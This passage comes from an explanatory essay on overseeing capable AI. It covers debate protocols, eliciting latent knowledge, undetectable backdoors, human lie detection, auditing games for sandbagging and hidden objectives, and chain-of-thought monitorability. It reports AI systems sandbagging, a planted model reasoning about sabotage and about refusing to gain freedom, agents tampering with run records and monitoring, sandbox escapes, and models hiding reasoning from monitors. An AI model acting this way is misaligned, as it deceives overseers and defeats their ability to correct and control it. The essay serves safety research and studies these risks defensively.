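*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims but gives the opponent an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a part where she thinks his estimate is wrong and states whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. Her reward depends on the size of the error she finds.

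Suppose Alice splits a claim into four parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each part a 75% chance of being true. Alice can only pick at random, and will probably pick a true part, for which Bob's estimate is off by 25 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, he will be off by only about six points. She therefore gains little from a flaw she can't locate herself. The proof shows that Bob needs only moderately more computing than Alice, as long as she splits each claim into few parts. With $q$ parts, the upper limit on the computing he needs contains the factor $2^{3q}$, which is 4,096 for four parts but about a billion for ten.

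For a true argument to win, Alice must know the answer to every part of it, and the argument must be *stable*. If each part has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some modest number $\rho$. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority, which gives $\rho = 4$. But if an argument has $q$ parts and all of them must hold, then $\rho = q$, and the method is no cheaper than writing out the full proof. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that left an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and joined the paper as authors of the revision dated July 2026.

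When an argument isn't stable, an honest estimator can still beat a false claim on average, but some correct arguments will lose too. Operators would be safer, but they would have to reject some good work. Winning on average may also not be enough against a malicious AI, which might need to get only one false claim accepted. At the setting where the theorem guarantees at least 95% correct answers, a coding agent could still be wrong about 5,000 of its 100,000 weekly actions. Operators could demand greater accuracy, but the limit on Bob's effort quadruples each time they halve the permitted error.

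Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is enough if the task is *robust*, meaning that a small share of wrong human judgements would not change the outcome. The verifier can then rely on spot checks. If a task can tolerate errors in 1% of the judgements, 300 random checks have a more than 95% chance of finding at least one error when the error rate is above 1%. The same 300 checks would find one harmful change among 100,000 actions only 0.3% of the time. Contracts and code are often not robust, and the 2023 debate paper cites misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A malicious AI would look for this kind of weakness, where one small change does a lot of harm.

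### When the AI knows that the sensor is wrong

All of these methods depend on some fact that the judge can rely on. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Doubly-efficient debate treats readings from cameras and other sensors as given, so it cannot help if the readings are false.

Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault and the operators watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI has worked out that the diamond is gone, and this affects its predictions about what will happen next, but every check the operators can make suggests that the diamond is still there. The problem of getting the AI to tell them what it knows is called *eliciting latent knowledge*.

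The operators could train the AI to answer questions about the vault, using cases where they know the truth. But an AI that reports what it knows and an AI that predicts what a person would conclude from the camera would give the same answers in all those cases, so training would reward them equally. Their answers would differ only when the camera was misleading, and then the operators would reward the wrong one. More generally, Barnes and Christiano say that when supervisors can't find out the truth, incentives tend to favour answers that sound plausible to them.

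As with Xu's plausible leaks, the operators need new evidence. A sensor that fails for different reasons, such as a scale under the diamond, would provide it unless someone had tampered with the scale too. If the knowledge affects the AI's predictions, it must exist somewhere inside the AI, so operators might find it if they could read the AI's internal activity.

### Limits on inspection and filtering

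The backdoor proof that Yampolskiy cites, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours can't be found by any feasible inspection. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under similar assumptions that some language models can receive harmful prompts that are indistinguishable from innocent ones to any filter that runs much faster than the model.

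Like the backdoor proof, this one shows only that such models can exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that theirs behave in contrived ways. They also show that a filter that checks a model's outputs can fail even if it has more computing power than the model, because telling which outputs are harmful can itself be too hard.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) found a limit to the result on inspection. If a backdoor enters a model only through the labels on its training examples, a defender with full access to the model can reconstruct the condition that triggers it, using no more labelled examples than the attacker needed. This is because a training process that can teach the condition to the attacker's model can also teach it to the defender's. The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which may be hard to obtain if the trigger is rare. Kaneko's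 result doesn't cover attackers who alter the weights directly or control the randomness used in training.

The impossibility proofs assume that certain problems are too hard for any efficient program, and in 2026 AI systems overturned several beliefs about what is hard. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents Anthropic's algorithm, whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of variables. That does not make it polynomial, and the two impossibility results survive because the usual cryptographic assumptions rule out only polynomial-time attacks. Little has changed in practice either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on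 any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could come close to storing an input that large.

Whether P = NP is an open question. A proof that they are equal would mean that efficient programs could break the kinds of cryptography these results depend on, and that finding an answer is never much harder than checking one.

AI systems have also found attacks on particular cryptographic schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the US government's new post-quantum standards, which rely on different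 mathematics, were unaffected.

The general results still hold after 2026, but some of the specific constructions may not. Breaking one scheme does not refute the assumption that some secure scheme exists. Ball and colleagues prove versions of their result from such general assumptions, although in these versions the model cooperates with the malicious user. Their main result needs "time-lock puzzles", which are quick to set but slow to solve. The classic construction uses numbers that are hard to factor, so a fast factoring method would break it. The 2022 result for inspectors with full access relies on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the December weaknesses as unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, so their announcement does not settle how secure the lattice assumption is.

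Cryptography sometimes protects the overseer as well. Some of Chen and colleagues' protocols rely on it to stop the prover from cheating, so an AI that could break the cryptography might get false claims past those protocols.

### Work with and without a specification

A weak overseer can check the work of an AI of any capability if the overseer can define exactly what it wants and the AI can supply a proof that a simple program can verify. For example, the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. The checker could verify these proofs without being able to discover the algorithms itself. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Szeider checked this for OpenAI's proof and found the statement correct, though its bound is somewhat weaker than the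 paper's.

Anthropic's two attacks on cryptography show that some results are harder to verify than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), says the attack on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weakened version of the scheme and see it recover the keys. The attack on AES is a subtler speed-up and harder to confirm. Formal proofs can help, but experts often still have to check the theorem's wording.

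For much of a coding agent's work, nobody can write a theorem that covers everything the code must and must not do. Suppose the company asks its agent to improve a billing system. The company could require proofs that the new code never crashes and always charges customers the right amount, and a malicious agent could supply both. The code could still send customer records to another server, unless the company had thought to require a proof that it doesn't. To list everything that must not happen, the company has to predict what the agent might try, and this is where the agent's better reasoning helps it most.

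The company could refuse any change that lacks a complete specification, but it would lose much of the help it wanted, like Conitzer's ants. Many tasks that companies give to agents, such as choosing which experiment to run next, have no specification at all. A malicious agent can steer such a choice without making any claim that a proof could refute, and the overseer can only judge whether the choice looks sensible.

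## How well people detect deception and hidden aims

When a task has no specification, an overseer has to judge whether the work is honest. Psychologists have studied a simple form of this judgement for decades by asking people to distinguish lies from truths.

### Slightly better than a coin toss

In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled studies of how well people detect lies, covering 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges had to tell true statements from false ones in real time, with no training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, so they tended to judge statements as true.

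Suppose a security officer of average skill interviews 101 employees, one of whom is a spy. The officer will wrongly suspect about 39 of the 100 honest employees, and will more likely than not believe the spy.

Choosing better judges doesn't help much. Bond and DePaulo looked at individual scores in a later analysis, described in Science News' *Lie defectives*. The best judges scored about 75%, no higher than the luckiest guesser would have, and experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) combined 108 studies with 16,537 participants and found that police officers, court judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students, and that confidence had no significant relation to accuracy.

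Many people also look for the wrong signs. The communication researcher Timothy Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. But no single word, gesture or bodily reaction is unique to lying, according to The Jury Expert's *Looking for Lying in All the Wrong Places* (2015). People may fail to detect lies because they rely on bad cues or because there are too few good ones. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations and found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). Relying on that impression would be a poor way to oversee a capable AI, since its work seldom looks incompetent.

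All these judges had little evidence beyond the statement and its delivery. When someone can check an alibi against a phone record, their success depends mostly on the record. The 54% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well an overseer can detect deception using logs, test results and reruns. It is more relevant when an overseer asks an AI whether it did anything wrong and judges how sincere the answer sounds.

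### What exposed Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked mostly in Soviet counterintelligence, began spying for Moscow in November 1979 and continued, with long breaks, until his arrest in February 2001. He betrayed dozens of people who were secretly helping the United States and contributed to the execution of at least three. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Office of the Inspector General (OIG) at the US Department of Justice, examines how he went undetected for so long.

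The FBI tried to identify the spy by deduction and failed. In 1986 it learned that the Soviets had arrested its two most important Soviet sources, and it formed a task force to find out why. The bureau's document controls were so poor that the task force could not establish who had known about the two men. It did not investigate any of the employees who had known, and in 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. In the 1990s investigators decided that the spy worked at the CIA and pursued an innocent CIA officer for years. He sometimes behaved suspiciously, which helped convince them that he was the spy, and they sent prosecutors a 70-page report on him.

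The evidence that finally identified Hanssen came from the KGB. He had never told his handlers his name, so the KGB's file on him did not contain it, but the KGB had kept a recording of a 1986 telephone call and a plastic bag in which he had wrapped a delivery. The FBI paid $7 million for the file, according to LAist's *Robert Hanssen a brief history*. Time's *The FBI Spy* reports that laboratory experts found two fingerprints on the bag and checked them against every set in the bureau's personnel files. The *Hanssen affidavit*, which the FBI wrote to obtain his arrest, adds that two analysts who had worked with him for at least five years recognised his voice on the recording.

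Neither Hanssen nor the FBI out-reasoned the other. The OIG concluded that he escaped detection "not because he was extraordinarily clever and crafty" but because the bureau's security was deeply flawed. He put KGB cash into a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash, and the supervisor dismissed it. Hanssen also searched the FBI's case database for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him. The affidavit lists such a search on 25 July 1997. The system recorded it, but the FBI reviewed those records only after an allegation, so nobody read the entry for more than three years.

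This is one case, and it depended on a seller who had access to the KGB's file. A malicious AI may have no accomplice who keeps evidence against it. The database log is a closer parallel, because the FBI already had that evidence and would have needed no special insight to find it. The OIG also reports that senior managers had rejected random lie-detector tests after an earlier spy scandal, largely because they feared false positives. Operators who set a monitor's alarm threshold must also weigh false alarms against missed deception.

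### Wrong answers that look right

An AI can mislead its reviewers without a hidden aim if its training rewards work that people approve of. Many developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people would rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training made a model's answers better or only more convincing.

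In the first experiment, 35 people with experience of careful reading had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They had the passage and a model's argument for one of the answers. In the second, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. None of the participants knew whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

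The training barely changed how often the models were right, but reviewers approved their work more often. The share of wrong programs that reviewers accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. For wrong answers about the passages, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one training reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. With the first reward, the reviewers' overall error rate reached 58.5%, worse than random guessing, even though they could read the passage.

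In a pilot study, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, the model's incorrect programs could pass all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote. They were also harder to read, which made reviewers rely even more on those tests.

Other researchers have found serious faults in the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut off the passages so early that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The program that assigned the rewards was not given the passage either. The model therefore learned to sound right because it could not learn to answer correctly. When they repeated one of the three set-ups with a newer model and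 full passages, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour disappeared. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short.

This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF makes models as misleading as the original figures suggest. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and their objections do not affect its finding that attentive people accepted many more of a model's wrong answers when its training had rewarded it for seeming right. A malicious AI would have its own reason to seem right, even if its developers had designed the rewards well.

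People also miss flaws that nobody tried to hide. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers wrote security-related code with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They knew that the researchers would assess its security. Copilot helped them write working code, but none produced a fully secure program with or without it, and many did not realise that their code was insecure. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether AI makes code less secure, but it does suggest that a malicious coding agent could hide a security flaw by making it look like the ones that professionals already overlook.

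### One adviser or two opposed ones

The theory of debate assumes a judge who reasons perfectly about short statements. Experiments with real judges usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story they could not see, while the advisers could read it and quote from it. When the advisers were people, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser. With AI advisers, the figures were 78% and 80%, a difference too small to show which method worked better. The single AI adviser did little to mislead judges, partly because the models of 2023 argued badly for wrong answers, which human advisers did better. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges'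 mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

A wider capability gap between adviser and judge seems to make the judge less accurate when there is a single adviser, but more accurate when advisers debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an experiment in which judges agreed more often with a single adviser as it became stronger, which made them less accurate. But in debates where the debaters had a text that the judge did not have, training the debaters to be more persuasive made judges more accurate.

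*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges who already held an opinion, which is a harder test. People with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Among those with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate between AIs, but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a conversation with a single AI adviser, which talked some of them out of correct beliefs.

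*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, and neither had a hidden text to quote from. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. When several judges combined their verdicts in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

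Even after a debate, individual judges were wrong more than four times in ten, which is too often for an operator deciding whether a particular change is sabotage. Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one statement improved judgements about related ones. Chance could easily produce the rise they found, from 50.6% to 58.4%, although they describe the benefit as transferring.

Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance. Companies that want to replace the human judge with a cheaper model can't assume they will get the same results as with humans.

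### Searching a model for a planted secret

An auditor has a harder job than a debate judge, because nobody gives the auditor two answers to choose between. In an *auditing game*, one group trains a model to have a hidden property, and another group tries to find the property without being told what it is.

Anthropic organised an early game of this kind in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, then trained it further to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. This result is encouraging, but the game used only one model, which did have a hidden objective, so it cannot show how often the same teams would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

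*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by UK AISI with five models. Two of them deliberately underperformed on tests unless their input contained a secret trigger, and the other three did not. One of the two, Cedar, imitated the answers of a much smaller model. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11, with the trigger but answered 8 without it. The team that set up the hidden underperformance also gave some models odd but harmless habits to mislead the auditors.

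The auditors, a team of three or four, spent 160 person-hours on the models. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes that looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought it was, after each phase, that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it was | Without training it | After being allowed to train it |
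|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on a hacking exercise | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with a habit of using double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, they were right about only one model, while random guessing would have been right about two or three. They suspected every benign model and said that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

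Being able to train the models made the biggest difference. The auditors showed Cedar a single correct answer to a test question, and its scores rose so sharply that it must have had the ability all along. They also became less suspicious of Maple, but they lost their correct suspicion of Oak and finished with two right out of five. They did not have time to train Oak on the hacking exercise, which later analysis suggests would probably have exposed it. They also did not know when to trust their probes, which had pointed to real sandbagging in the first phase but had raised false alarms over the harmless habits.

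Taylor and colleagues found that removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on one correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An operator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof, because they can train every model this way and measure the result, provided somebody can supply a correct example.

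### Many more models, and an AI as the auditor

Games with human auditors are slow, and people cannot replay one once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation.

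With an ordinary chat window, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many different openings, which the target then continued as plain text instead of replying as a chat assistant. The same technique without the second model brought no improvement, mainly because the auditor rarely used it. In two thirds of the runs where the technique was available, the auditor never tried it.

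Tools for reading a model's internal activity gave more uneven results. They helped with models that were easy to audit but made the auditor slightly worse, on average, with those trained most thoroughly against confessing. One model secretly cheated on programming tests by writing the expected answers directly into its code. A tool showed that it was responding to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and never formed the right hypothesis. A newer tool from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, which translates internal activity into sentences, may help with this. The researchers report in their Transformer Circuits Thread that auditors using it can succeed even without seeing the training data.

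How researchers had planted a behaviour made as much difference as any tool. Across all tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger training. With these models, no tool beat the chat window by more than about two percentage points.

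### When nobody planted the secret

The main objection to auditing games is that nobody knows which of these models, if any, resembles an AI that has developed a hidden aim by itself. The researchers who run the games largely accept this objection. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would also help with natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found large differences even among planted behaviours. In models with hidden biases, auditors found racial bias most often and age bias least often, and they did much better with models that tended to put their bias into words.

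There is some direct evidence that detection methods that work on one model can fail on another. Wen and colleagues tested a kind of probe that had almost perfectly recognised when a model with a planted backdoor was writing flawed code. On their own model, which had learned to write misleading programs as an unintended result of training, the probe did little better than chance. But a small model that writes a wrong program may have no internal sign that it is wrong. If so, the probe found no deception because there was none, and the result is weak evidence about how probes would perform on an AI that knows what it is hiding.

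Planted secrets could be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a secret changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas an aim that emerged throughout training might be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues warn that one correct example may restore full performance more easily in a model with a secret trigger than in one that underperforms for its own reasons. The latter could also adapt to the audit, which no model in these games was trying to do.

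The models in UK AISI's game could also be harder to catch than a model that works out for itself when to underperform. The hiding team trained them directly to underperform, so they didn't have to reason about it, and the auditors had no incriminating reasoning to read. A model that makes the decision itself might leave such reasoning behind. The hiding team also knew roughly which methods the auditors would use and chose its tricks accordingly. But the game only measured how well people could find what other people had hidden in a model. It didn't test how auditors would do against an AI that chose for itself how to hide and was more capable than they were.

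Detecting a hidden aim can depend on seeing the model's reasoning, as a 2026 audit by Anthropic shows. The audited model had been given the aim of sabotaging the company. In one test, someone cited an override policy to try to get it to release an AI model outside the company without authorisation. The model looked up the policy, found that it did not exist, and refused. An overseer who saw only its actions would have judged this exemplary. But the model had written in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic", and that if this was a test, refusing might earn it more freedom for sabotage later.

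## Reading an AI's reasoning instead of predicting it

In Anthropic's audit, the model had written down its plan to sabotage the company, so the overseer did not have to guess that a polite refusal was part of it. Similarly, a chess beginner can't foresee a trap set by Kasparov, but if he muttered "if she takes the knight, I mate in three" as he played, she would leave the knight alone without needing to be any better at chess.

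An AI can reason in language its operators don't understand, or plan something malicious without writing the plan down. In either case, the operators wouldn't learn of the plan by reading its reasoning.

UK AISI defines the *monitorability* of an AI system as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Unlike Yampolskiy's definition, this one doesn't require anyone to predict what the system will be able to do.

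### Why hard tasks push reasoning into the text

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought may reveal misbehaviour. The first is that models often write down their plans even when they don't need to. Researchers have found phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in models' reasoning, though this habit may disappear with the next round of training. The second is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning.

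The necessity argument depends on how current models work. Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer, which produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model runs through a fixed stack of layers from bottom to top. Later tokens can use intermediate results from earlier ones, but only in layers above the one that produced them. A result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and then reads it.

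If the stack has $L$ layers, and each layer counts as one step of reasoning, the longest chain of steps that build on one another is therefore about

$$L \text{ steps without writing, and up to } nL \text{ steps after writing } n \text{ tokens.}$$

A model with 100 layers has about 100 such steps available if it answers immediately, and up to 100,000 if it first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Similarly, most people can't multiply two six-digit numbers without writing down the partial results.

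Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently hard tasks, and that people can by default understand what it writes there. The second conclusion is an observation about current models. A model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings, but models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do.

In 2025, Scott Emmons and other researchers gave models hints to test whether they write out their reasoning when they need it to reach an answer. The models readily followed a simple hint, even a wrong one. When using the hint required a real calculation, they had to work through the calculation in their chain of thought. Arav Dhoot reports the same effect in eleven models he studied.

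This suggests a different threshold for concealment. Let $h$ be the difficulty of the hardest task a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and $d$ the difficulty of the reasoning that a harmful act requires. If $d$ is greater than $h$, some of that reasoning has to appear in the text, even if the model is far more capable than its overseer. Once $h$ rises above $d$, the model can do the reasoning without writing it down, and the overseer may see none of it.

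The difficulty $d$ covers only the malicious part of the work. The coding agent may need hours of written reasoning to improve a billing system but almost none to decide to leave out one security check. Korbak and colleagues accept that a chain of thought could contain only harmless reasoning while the incriminating part stays hidden. They think many of the most severe harms, such as an AI copying itself to outside computers, probably require long planning. But as operators trust agents with more important work, some serious harms will need less planning. For example, an agent with permission to delete a hospital's records can do great damage without a complicated plan.

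### From six minutes to forty

In results published in December 2026, UK AISI estimated $h$ by giving models mathematics problems and allowing no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while models tested earlier had managed only problems worth about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for a student, not how long the model takes. The figures appear in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

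In forty minutes, a person can think of several places to hide a flaw in a program and consider who will review each one. Astra may not be able to do the same without writing. Competition problems are short and self-contained, and models have seen many of them in training, whereas planning against an overseer depends on facts about a particular company and its staff. A model's limit for unwritten planning could therefore be well below its limit for unwritten mathematics. A long project gives an agent many chances to think briefly without writing, but it will need to keep notes somewhere to build a long chain of conclusions.

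Other developers report changes in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, according to 凤凰网. UK AISI had expected some decline, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties overseers rely on are weakening faster than expected.

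Operators can sometimes keep more of the reasoning visible. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. A company could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with an equally capable smaller model that reasons at greater length. This takes more computing power, but it lowers $h$ without changing the task.

Watching actions alone is also becoming less reliable. When UK AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did. This result comes from the weakest sandbox and excludes the many runs in which models refused to try. The monitor still caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

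### Models that control what they write

A model that has to write out its reasoning may still be able to choose what it leaves out. *Chain-of-thought controllability* is a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning text, such as to omit a certain kind of content. Overseers want this ability to be low. In earlier tests, OpenAI found that leading models were surprisingly bad at following such instructions. Larger models did somewhat better, but control fell quickly when models had more training after the initial stage or thought for longer.

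GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra, for reasoning of the same length. When testers prompted the models to evade oversight, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of the earlier model's misbehaviour but less than 11% of Astra's. The rise in control is a loss for overseers, though Forkast describes it as an improvement.

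UK AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving out specified content. They still have trouble keeping it up when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. A small chance of slipping adds up over that length. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of revealing the forbidden content in every thousand words it writes. It will get through the first thousand words 95% of the time, but through 40,000 words only

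$$0.95^{40} \approx 13\%$$

of the time. The same calculation shows how quickly this protection could weaken. If the chance of a slip fell to 0.5% per thousand words, the model would get through all 40,000 words about 82% of the time.

In Astra's system card, which describes the model's safety, OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of the model hiding one line of reasoning inside ordinary text about something else. It concludes that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This further supports the necessity argument for long and difficult plans, but not for harm that takes little thought.

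In most of these tests, the model had instructions to control or hide its reasoning. UK AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. That is reassuring about Astra, but much less so about a malicious AI, which would hide its reasoning without being told to.

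Models may also recognise the tests. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. Overseers know about Mythos's and Gemini's suspicions only because the models wrote them down. If a future model has the same suspicion but doesn't write it down, overseers will see good behaviour and have no reason to discount it.

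So far, reading a model's reasoning has often worked when models actually misbehaved. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, but that their reasoning remained transparent. The Mythos 5 package incident is an exception, because the model's written reasoning would have misled some of Anthropic's monitors.

### Better prediction, less writing

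OpenAI says it did not intend Astra to write out its reasoning less often than earlier models. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, links this kind of change to *pretraining*, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. A standard measure of how well it does this is *perplexity*. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$, its perplexity over $N$ tokens is

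$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. The study found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it out.

One plausible explanation is that human writing leaves out a lot of the work behind it. A textbook may state a problem and print the answer on the next line. To predict that answer, the model has to do the missing work in its activations, and it can do more of this work as it gets better at prediction.

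This is awkward for developers who want to preserve monitorability, because lower perplexity is their main goal in pretraining. The study also found that some architecture changes improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers call unwritten reasoning and control imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but still expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the study's senior authors, told reporters he expects the same, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*.

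In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) collects evidence that a model's perplexity after pretraining correlates strongly with what it can later do without a chain of thought. Draganover asks every leading developer to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. If the correlation holds, developers could estimate $h$ at the end of pretraining, before they give the model tools or access to anything important.

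### Architectures that reason without text

The necessity argument would fail for a model that could send results from the top of its stack of layers back to the bottom without writing them. Researchers have built experimental models that do this by reasoning in their activations, which is called *latent reasoning*. A milder change is the looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. It can therefore take more steps without text, as if it had a larger $L$.

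The news outlet The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that may have made its thinking less transparent, and draganover cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI disputes The Information's account. Redwood Research (2026) argues that companies should regularly publish externally verified information about how far their architectures allow latent reasoning, so that outsiders do not have to rely on leaks and denials. It adds that agents might also communicate through activations. If they did, an overseer could no longer monitor that communication by reading the agents' messages.

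The 25 experts UK AISI interviewed for its May 2026 report disagreed about whether latent reasoning would replace reasoning in text. If it did, overseers would lose one of their strongest sources of evidence, regardless of how capable the model was. But developers choose a model's architecture, so they can avoid this loss, unlike a growing capability gap. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers consider monitorability when making such choices and publicly explain any release of a model whose reasoning can't be monitored. Developers could also return to an earlier version of a model if its monitorability falls during training. A developer that did so might end up with a less capable product than its competitors', which was Vinge's objection to building in safety rules.

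### What current oversight rests on

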